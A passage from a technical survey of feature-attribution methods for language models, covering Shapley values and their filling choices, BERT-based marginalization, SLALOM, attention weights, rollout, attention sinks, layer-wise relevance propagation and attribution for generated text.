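where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words. With two redundant cues, whichever arrives first gets all the credit, so each averages half. The values satisfy completeness, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also require that a word's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that raises its contribution or leaves it the same, whichever other words are present. They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet these conditions and give zero to absent features.

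The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, which means $2^n$ runs. That is 1,048,576 for a sentence of 20 words, and about $10^{90}$ for a text of 299 tokens, the average length in one reading-comprehension dataset that Pham and colleagues used. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with the weights

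$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of words the copy keeps. In a ten-word text, a copy that keeps one word or loses one word has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME, in contrast, gives nearly empty copies very little weight. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) uses this similarity to treat both methods as local approximations of the same function. The choice of weights can therefore change which words get high scores, even when the model and the text stay the same.

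Kernel SHAP took 11.56 seconds per text in Leemann and colleagues' comparison. A variant called Partition SHAP reportedly needs only $n^2$ runs, or 400 for the 20-word sentence, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) still consider perturbation methods too computationally demanding for models that write long answers. They train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses, and can then explain a new response without running the original model again. The scores describe the original model only as far as the separate network resembles it.

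### How correlated features share credit

To compute $v(S)$, the software needs a way to run the model without the missing words. It can delete them or insert mask tokens, but it can also try many replacements and average the outputs. There are two common ways to choose the replacements. Independent filling draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features still present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

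where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Conditional filling draws only from cases that match the features still present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

These are also called the interventional and observational versions of Shapley values. The two versions agree when the features are independent but can differ sharply otherwise.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model simply returns the first feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the calculation is as follows:

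| | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Under conditional filling, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. $x_2$ gets the whole increase of 0.5 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. Its average is 0.25, which is half the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

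Suppose that $x_1$ is "10/10" and $x_2$ is "masterpiece", and that every review in a collection contains both or neither. A classifier could use the rating, the word or the average of the two, and all three versions would give the same output on any review in the collection. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25 in all three cases, because it never uses inputs outside the data. Independent filling gives (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) respectively, so it shows which features the classifier uses.

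### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, but conditional distributions are hard to compute, so in practice they assumed that features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the correct definition and warn other researchers against "improving" on it. A model's inputs cause its output, so we can learn what one input does by setting it and observing the output. Setting $x_2$ in the model's input has no effect on $x_1$, however closely the two are related in the world. Shapley's axioms do not rule out conditional filling, because they guarantee a value of zero only to a player who never changes $v$. Under conditional filling, $x_2$ changes $v$ even though it never changes $f$.

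The main objection to independent filling is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, 0) in the example. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features. Some of the inputs the method creates lie far from any training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional scores. The set-up almost guarantees this result, because setting a feature in a logistic regression to its average changes the log odds by exactly the size of its interventional score, so the experiment mostly illustrates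 how those scores are defined.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because observational scores also credit the dropped genes. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that ranking. However, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes did about as well with interventional scores. It took seconds to train, while preparing the observational scores took six hours.

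Crediting unused features can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues used data from a health survey of 25,535 people to predict mortality with a model that did not include body mass index, and the observational scores still gave body mass index credit. Such a score might reveal that a model uses other features as a proxy for a sensitive one that its developers left out. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to know which inputs the model uses, and Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations.

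*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* repeats the division by purpose but presents causal methods as an interesting alternative. One of these, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), uses knowledge of which features influence others to separate each feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. We may have that knowledge for age and blood pressure, but it is hard to imagine a causal diagram for the words of a film review. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of version as a source of controversy. Independent filling has the stronger case for finding shortcuts, despite the strange inputs, because developers need to distinguish between models that conditional filling treats as identical.

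### Letting a language model fill the gap

Text from which a method has deleted words is often unnatural, and a language model can repair it. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide one word, ask BERT for likely replacements, and average the classifier's predictions over them:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)\; p_{\text{BERT}}(w \mid x_{-i})$$

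where $w$ ranges over the possible replacements. The score is the difference in log odds between the original prediction and this average. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a", one of BERT's suggestions, gave 0.977. Across 500 explanations, the average score of neutral words was 0.053 with BERT's replacements and 0.175 with padding. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skip very unlikely ones. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with only the ten likeliest.

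This is conditional filling applied to occlusion, and it can cause misses. In the example where $f = x_1$, hiding $x_1$ has no effect because the filler always recovers its value from $x_2$. Hiding $x_2$ has no effect either, so both features score zero and occlusion misses $x_1$. With Shapley values, conditional filling causes a false alarm instead.

Pham and colleagues found the same problem in real text. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives the hidden word "stepping" a probability of 0.979. The average prediction is then almost entirely the original prediction, so the predicted probability can fall by at most 0.021, whatever the classifier does with the word. Scores for such predictable words stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights.

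A numerical rating could disappear from an explanation in the same way. If a review is full of praise and ends in "9/10", a language model will probably suggest other high ratings as replacements. These preserve the correlation that the developer is trying to investigate, so a classifier that relies entirely on the number would still predict "positive", and the number would get a low score.

Replacing words with BERT's predictions instead of deleting them produced more natural text, but it did not make occlusion more faithful in Pham and colleagues' tests. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of words, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy, which should fall further if those words mattered more. Accuracy fell to 74.59% when deletion was used to score the words and to 76.22% when BERT's replacements were used. The other retraining comparisons for occlusion showed no significant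 difference. BERT's replacements did consistently help LIME in retraining tests, perhaps because LIME deletes about half the words in each copy of the text, which leaves many more gaps to fill.

### Whether attention can add

LIME and SHAP both summarise a model with one number per word, and the numbers are supposed to add up. Leemann and colleagues argue that this form does not suit transformers. An additive model computes

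$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

where $w(t_i)$ is a fixed weight for token $t_i$ and $b$ is a constant. Consider a text made of $k$ copies of "perfect". An additive model adds the weight of "perfect" once for every copy. In a transformer, all the copies have the same embedding, so an attention head gives each a weight of $1/k$ and reads the same value vector $v$ from each:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

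The result does not depend on $k$, and neither does the embedding that the skip connection adds. Everything after the attention step therefore receives the same input, and the logit is the same for one copy as for ten. The transformer can match the additive model only if that model gives "perfect" a weight of zero.

The basic proof assumes a single layer and no position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. The proof also holds for multiple heads, because each head computes an average of this kind. It extends to more layers because identical inputs produce identical outputs at every position, and these become identical inputs to the next layer. It also covers additive models in which a token's weight depends on its position.

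Real models depart from these assumptions. The proof treats BERT's special starting token like any other token. If a head scores all tokens equally, one copy of "perfect" next to the special token gets half the attention, two copies get two thirds, and three get three quarters. The output can then rise with each added copy, though by less each time. Position embeddings could also contain information about the text's length. Leemann and colleagues reply that a network of realistic size could not use this information to undo the averaging for every possible text. This is plausible but is not part of the proof.

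The contradiction also requires texts of different lengths. If every text has exactly $n$ tokens, a head that gives each token a weight of $1/n$ computes a sum divided by a constant, which is an additive model. So the theorem is a problem for explanations that delete words, but it does not rule out an additive description when mask tokens keep the length fixed.

Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with position embeddings, on texts they generated from ten words with fixed weights, including 1.5 for "perfect". Small fully connected networks learned the additive rule well, but the transformers' outputs hardly changed with more copies of "perfect". One four-layer BERT gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". To fit these numbers, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of zero as the second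 word, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", whereas BERT's output was 0.0.

Leemann and colleagues also report that SHAP failed to recover the true weight of 1.5 from BERT and GPT-2, overestimating it in short texts and underestimating it in long ones. These estimates were wrong about the data, but not necessarily about the models. If a model gives the same output for one copy of a word as for ten, dividing that output among the ten copies describes the model correctly.

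### Two scores per word

Their alternative, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), is a surrogate that imitates attention. Each token gets a value $v$, which is the output it would produce alone, and an importance $s$, which sets its weight relative to the other tokens:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

When "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6, and both words are equally important, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0. In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

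To test the surrogate, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real texts and predicted the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method. Its advantage mostly disappeared when they tested only the ranking of words. On IMDB reviews, a single score derived from SLALOM's two did as well as SHAP on average, and for BERT it was almost level with LIME. The second score therefore helps a developer predict what an edit will do, but matters less for deciding which words to look at first. SLALOM is also fast, and its quickest version took 2.03 seconds per text.

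If "not" and "bad" are both negative alone, SLALOM cannot give "not bad" a positive score, because it takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, which cannot lie outside their range. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores individual tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases.

### Explanatory inversion

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigate whether explanations work backwards from a model's output. They describe explanatory inversion, a failure in which a method highlights a feature because it correlates with the output, even though the feature does not influence the output.

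To provoke it, they trained models on clean data and added a misleading cue only at inference, when the models were already complete. In the text experiment, a small BERT model learned to label a sentence 1 if it contained "apple" or "banana". Tan and colleagues then inserted a word such as "peach" into 95% of the test sentences with that label. They measured the effect with an inversion score:

$$\text{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

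$R$, or reliance on outputs, is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when someone alters that feature. $F$, or faithfulness, is the average change in output from removing each feature, weighted by its attribution. The added word raised the inversion score (on a scale from 0 to 100) from 60.9 to 70.8 for SHAP and from 62.3 to 68.0 for Integrated Gradients, but only from 58.0 to 58.5 for LIME.

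Their remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, alters each feature slightly several times without changing the prediction. It then divides each attribution by $1 + \lambda\delta$, where $\delta$ is the attribution's average change and $\lambda$ is a constant, so the attributions that changed most shrink by the largest factor. If a feature is wrongly marked as important but its attribution stays the same, $\delta$ is zero and the method doesn't correct the error.

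Tan and colleagues report that the remedy reduces inversion by 1.8% on average. Their results show that this figure is the average reduction, in percentage points, in how much the cue raises the inversion score. In four of the 15 combinations of model and method, the cue raised the score more with the remedy than without it. For LIME on text, one of these four, the increase went from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The inversion score itself fell in all 15 combinations, often by several points.

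The meaning of a lower score is unclear because the paper's definitions conflict. The paper first defines inversion as greatest when attributions do not respond to the input, but a proof in the appendix concludes that the inversion score rises as they respond more. A sentence under the definition of $R$ associates a higher $R$ with less inversion, but in the formula a higher $R$ raises the inversion score. The appendix also redefines $R$ as one minus the correlation, and the published numbers seem to follow that definition. In a linear model with correct attributions, a feature's attribution and the output move together, so the correlation should be close to 1, yet the paper reports an $R$ of 0. However, the proof that the remedy lowers $R$ fails under the appendix's definition because it relies on the correlation decreasing.

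$F$ has a different problem. If a sentence contains neither "apple" nor "banana", removing any word should leave the output unchanged, so $F$ is close to zero whatever the explanation highlights. This probably helps explain why the inversion scores for text were around 60 before anyone added a cue.

The experiment also depends on the models ignoring the cue. Tan and colleagues state that the cue leaves predictions unaffected, but they report no check. A model trained on clean data can't learn from it that "peach" goes with the label, but it could still respond to the word. The model was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, so its vector for "peach" may well lie close to those for "apple" and "banana". If it treats "peach" as another fruit that signals label 1, an explanation that highlights the word is correct.

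Occlusion and Shapley values with independent filling both give exactly zero to a feature that has no effect on the output. Both work on one input at a time, so a correlation between the cue and the labels across the test set cannot raise a score by itself. Yet in an experiment with numerical data, the cue's attribution rose under all four methods, including occlusion, which suggests that the model responded to the cue at least slightly.

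For text, Tan and colleagues added "peach" only to sentences that already contained "apple" or "banana", where the model's answer was probably 1 anyway. Accuracy on the altered sentences would therefore not show whether the model relies on "peach". A better check would be to insert the word into sentences that contain neither "apple" nor "banana" and see whether the logit for label 1 rises.

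## Attention weights and relevance propagation

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP run a model many times to score one text, but attention weights require no extra runs because a transformer computes them whenever it processes a text. Each head's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a developer can display them directly as a saliency map. If most of the weight falls on the rating "7/10", the map looks like direct evidence that the model relied on it.

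An attention head multiplies each token's weight by the token's value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the token contributes. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. A map of the weights would make the first token look nine times as important as the second, although its contribution is less than a fifth as long.

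The attention weights also leave out the skip connection, the feed-forward network and every later layer. They are never negative, and they are the same whether the developer asks about the "positive" or the "negative" class. The standard BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 sets of weights to choose from.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known experiments on this question used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients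 and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving words out. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

That contrast suggests that mixing information across positions is a cause. In a recurrent network, the vector at "superb" already contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. Transformers mix information in every layer, so the problem should affect them too.

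Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and often found very different weights that barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A different set that highlighted "was" gave the same output, 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. One exception was a classifier that identified diabetes patients from hospital records. Changing the weights did affect its output when it predicted diabetes, probably because a few words in the record are very strong indicators. A rating at the end of a review is also a strong indicator, so attention may be more reliable for some shortcuts than the average results suggest.

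In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Using the same kind of recurrent network, they trained models to match the original model's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The average distance between the two models' weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. The weights were easy to manipulate, though less so than the earlier experiment had implied.

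Wiegreffe and Pinter also forced the attention layer to weight every position equally. The F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. If a model performs almost as well without learned attention weights, shuffling those weights cannot reveal much about attention in general. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) similarly found that removing the largest weight had little effect in tasks with a single text, but a substantial effect in tasks that compare two texts or generate one.

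The best evidence for attention as an explanation came from testing a recurrent network's attention weights in a small network that processed each word without its context and used the weights to combine the results. On IMDB, the small network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. It scored 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ from the recurrent network. The recurrent network's weights therefore pick out words that are informative about the label. However, spurious cues are also informative about the label, and the test does not show that the recurrent network relied on the words it weighted heavily.

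Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as explanations depends on whether we want plausible or faithful ones. Agreement with gradients is a doubtful test of faithfulness. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth, and *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods often disagree with one another.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ran no new experiments but asked why anyone should use attention to find out which words affected a prediction. A developer can instead compute gradients with one extra line of code, and these cover the whole calculation from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes a single step. They also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. A developer who checked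 only the attention map would miss that shortcut. Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing for finding shortcuts, although gradients can also mislead. They still regard the role of attention inside a model as a legitimate subject of research.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, did study transformers. Their method, attention rollout, deals with mixing by tracing the weights back through the layers. It first averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W^l$, whose rows contain the weights that each position puts on all the others. It then averages this matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, and multiplies across the layers:

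$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,W^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens, the special starting token and "superb". In layer 1, the special token's attention weights are 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on "superb", which become 0.6 and 0.4 after averaging with the identity matrix. The weight of "superb" on itself is 0.6, which becomes 0.8. In layer 2, the special token's weights are 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on "superb", which become 0.9 and 0.1. Information from "superb" can reach the special token in layer 1 and stay there, which contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. It can also stay at "superb" in layer 1 and reach the special token in layer 2, which contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The rollout score for "superb" is the sum, 0.44, while its original attention weight in the last layer is 0.2.

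Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with a token for unknown words. The rank correlation with these measurements was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was smaller when they compared the scores with gradients, from 0.46 to 0.54. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout, too low to be of much use. Rollout may work best when one word, such as the subject of the verb, largely determines the answer.

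Rollout still ignores the value vectors and assumes that the skip connection always carries half the information. It also produces the same map for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds gradients and relevance scores to the attention weights so that the map depends on the class.

### Vector lengths and attention sinks

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, bring the value vectors back in. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

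$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's final linear step. They then score token $j$ by the length of its whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

The difference was large when Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT and 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts very large attention weights on full stops, commas and the special token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these positions are short, so the positions contribute little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, while for ordinary words it was close to zero. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words, although its attention weights show no such pattern.

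Vector length is also an imperfect measure of a token's effect, because vectors can cancel. If two tokens contribute (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), both get a score of 0.5, but together they leave the output unchanged. A long vector may also point in a direction that doesn't affect the logit the developer is asking about.

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign all its weight even when it has nothing useful to add. Putting that weight on a token with a short value vector leaves the running vector almost unchanged.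 One head in Gemma 7B puts its weight on the starting marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest.

The meaning of the first token does not explain this behaviour. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks even when the input was a random sequence of tokens. Sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters that used a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the value vector at the sink is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, across five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

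When a model that generates text puts most of its attention on the first token, a raw attention map mostly highlights a token that has nothing to do with the text. Rollout makes this worse. Suppose every later position puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token in every layer. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, so each layer moves 0.4 of the remaining score to the first token and leaves 0.6 on the others. The first token keeps whatever it receives, because these models cannot look ahead and it can therefore attend only to itself. After ten layers, all the other tokens together hold $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of the score. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models of this type unless developers corrected for it.

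Even a short vector can still affect the model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias, because it adds a similar vector at every position. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some sinks have long value vectors and can dominate a head's output. Sinks also limit how far information spreads. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that this altered the model's internal vectors much more when the starting marker had been removed. Occlusion could therefore give the marker a high score because removing it changes how the model works, even though the marker contains no evidence for the answer.

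### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the chosen logit and divides it among the inputs one layer at a time. Researchers first developed it for the pixels of an image. Its central principle is conservation, which means that the relevance a layer receives from above must equal the relevance it passes down. For a linear layer that computes $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

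$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

If the inputs are 3 and 2 and their weights are 2 and 1, the output is 6 + 2 = 8. The propagation rule then divides a relevance of 8 into 6 and 2. In this case the rule gives the same result as gradient times input.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. The first is attention, where a head multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input. For a product $a \times b$, gradient times input gives the whole product to each factor, so the scores add up to twice the output. Attention is more complicated because the weights come from a softmax. Under simplifying assumptions, Ali and colleagues derive

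$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $x_i$ are the vectors a head draws on, $x'_j$ are those that supply its queries, and $q_{:j}$ are the attention scores before the softmax. The last term is the error. It is usually not zero, because the scores depend on the same vectors that the head averages.

The second part is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance after this step is the total before it multiplied by

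$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 survives. Individual scores can still be large, but positive and negative scores cancel almost completely.

They solve this by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. Both steps are then linear, so the basic rule applies. Developers can do this by adding a few commands to the model's code and computing gradient times input as usual. In the example at the start of this section, if we treat the value vectors as the single numbers 0.1 and 5, the output is 0.59. The token with a weight of 0.9 gets 15% of the relevance, and the other gets 85%.

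Ali and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, tweets, images and molecules by removing or adding parts of the input in order of their scores. The method outperformed gradient times input, rollout and other attention-based methods in most of these tests. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Conservation does not guarantee faithfulness, since a method could satisfy it by assigning the entire logit to the first word.

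Because Ali and colleagues' rule treats the attention weights as constants, it gives no relevance to the query side of a head. A token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere gets no relevance from that head. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP (2024) instead divides the relevance of each product of attention weights and values equally between the two, and passes the weights' share back through a linear approximation of the softmax. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient version of AttnLRP that needs a single backward pass with modified rules.

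Researchers are still revising these rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for token positions, which earlier versions left out. Leemann and colleagues point out that developers have to adapt such methods to each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this drawback by applying LRP to the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps for computing gradients. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of leaving out a token. Some divergence is to be expected, because LRP, like Integrated Gradients, gives each token a share of the output.

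*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* proposes Grad-ELLM and compares it with raw attention, Integrated Gradients and other methods on two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Like Ali and colleagues' rule, Grad-ELLM multiplies a token's attention weight, its value vector and the gradient at the head's output, but it uses a less concentrated version of the weights and discards negative results. Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed high-scoring tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept those tokens and removed the rest.

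### Shortcuts spread over several tokens

A tokenizer may split "7/10" into "7", "/" and "10". Suppose an early head copies information from the first two tokens to the position of "10", and a head in the last layer moves the combined information to the special starting token. The attention weights and vector lengths in the last layer then highlight only "10". Rollout and LRP trace the information back to the input, so they can highlight all three tokens. LRP can also show which class the rating supports.

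None of these scores shows whether the model uses the tokens in combination or separately. Suppose an attention head reads the rating from "7" only if "/10" directs its attention there. Its output is $a \times b$, where $a$ is the attention weight, which depends on "/10", and $b$ is the content of "7". A second model treats the two as separate cues and outputs their average, $(a + b)/2$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, both outputs are 1.

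| | Product $a \times b$ | Average $(a+b)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for "/10" and "7" with the attention weight held constant | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Scores for "/10" and "7" with an equal split of the product | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output after setting either $a$ or $b$ to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Holding the attention weight constant gives "/10" a relevance score of zero in the first model. A developer might then conclude that any "7" pushes the verdict towards "positive", including the one in "7 years later". Splitting the relevance equally gives "/10" a share, but it also gives the two models identical scores. In a real transformer, "/10" would also influence the output by other routes, so its score would rarely be exactly zero even with the weight held constant.

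A developer can look for this kind of dependence by masking "/10" twice, once with recomputed attention weights and once with the original weights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* uses both procedures to assess attribution methods. If the output falls only when the weights are recomputed, "/10" affects the output by changing the attention weights.

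## Explaining text that a model generates

A classifier reads a review and returns one set of logits, so a developer only has to choose a class before computing an attribution. A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next prediction. The probability of a whole response is the product of these predictions. For a response of three tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

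$$P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the tokens in the order the model writes them. There is therefore no single output to explain. A developer can ask about one token or about the whole response, and must also decide whether the model's own earlier words can receive part of the credit.

### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen gives the example of a model that answers the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' with "Le chien est noir". Suppose a developer wants to explain "noir". If every preceding token can receive a score, Integrated Gradients attributes "noir" mostly to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive scores, "black" gets the highest score. The developer could also ask how the prompt influenced the whole French sentence. Each calculation can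 be correct, but they measure different things.

Nguyen proposes that researchers state the question in full as an Attribution Contract, which consists of five choices:

| Choice | Next-token question | Prompt-only question | Whole-span question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to explain | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all the French tokens |
| What stays fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The French sentence |
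| Output to explain | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Generation process | One token at a time | One token at a time | One token at a time |
| What can receive a score | The prompt and "Le chien est" | The prompt | The prompt |

Fixed tokens remain in the model's input, but the attribution method does not vary them. In Integrated Gradients, they keep their real embeddings throughout the path, so they score exactly zero. The list includes the generation process because some models do not generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many rounds, and a developer might want to know which round determined the answer.

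### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token could receive a score, 29% of the attribution (ignoring signs) went to the model's own words, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The other 36% went to the tokens that format the conversation, much of it to the starting token, which is an attention sink.

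Holding the model's own words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and on average shared only 56% of their top five tokens. One reason is that the gradients are now computed with the model's earlier words fully present, instead of fading towards the baseline along with the prompt.

The choice of score had a similar effect. Rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.57. Their gradients differ by a term that covers the whole vocabulary:

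$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

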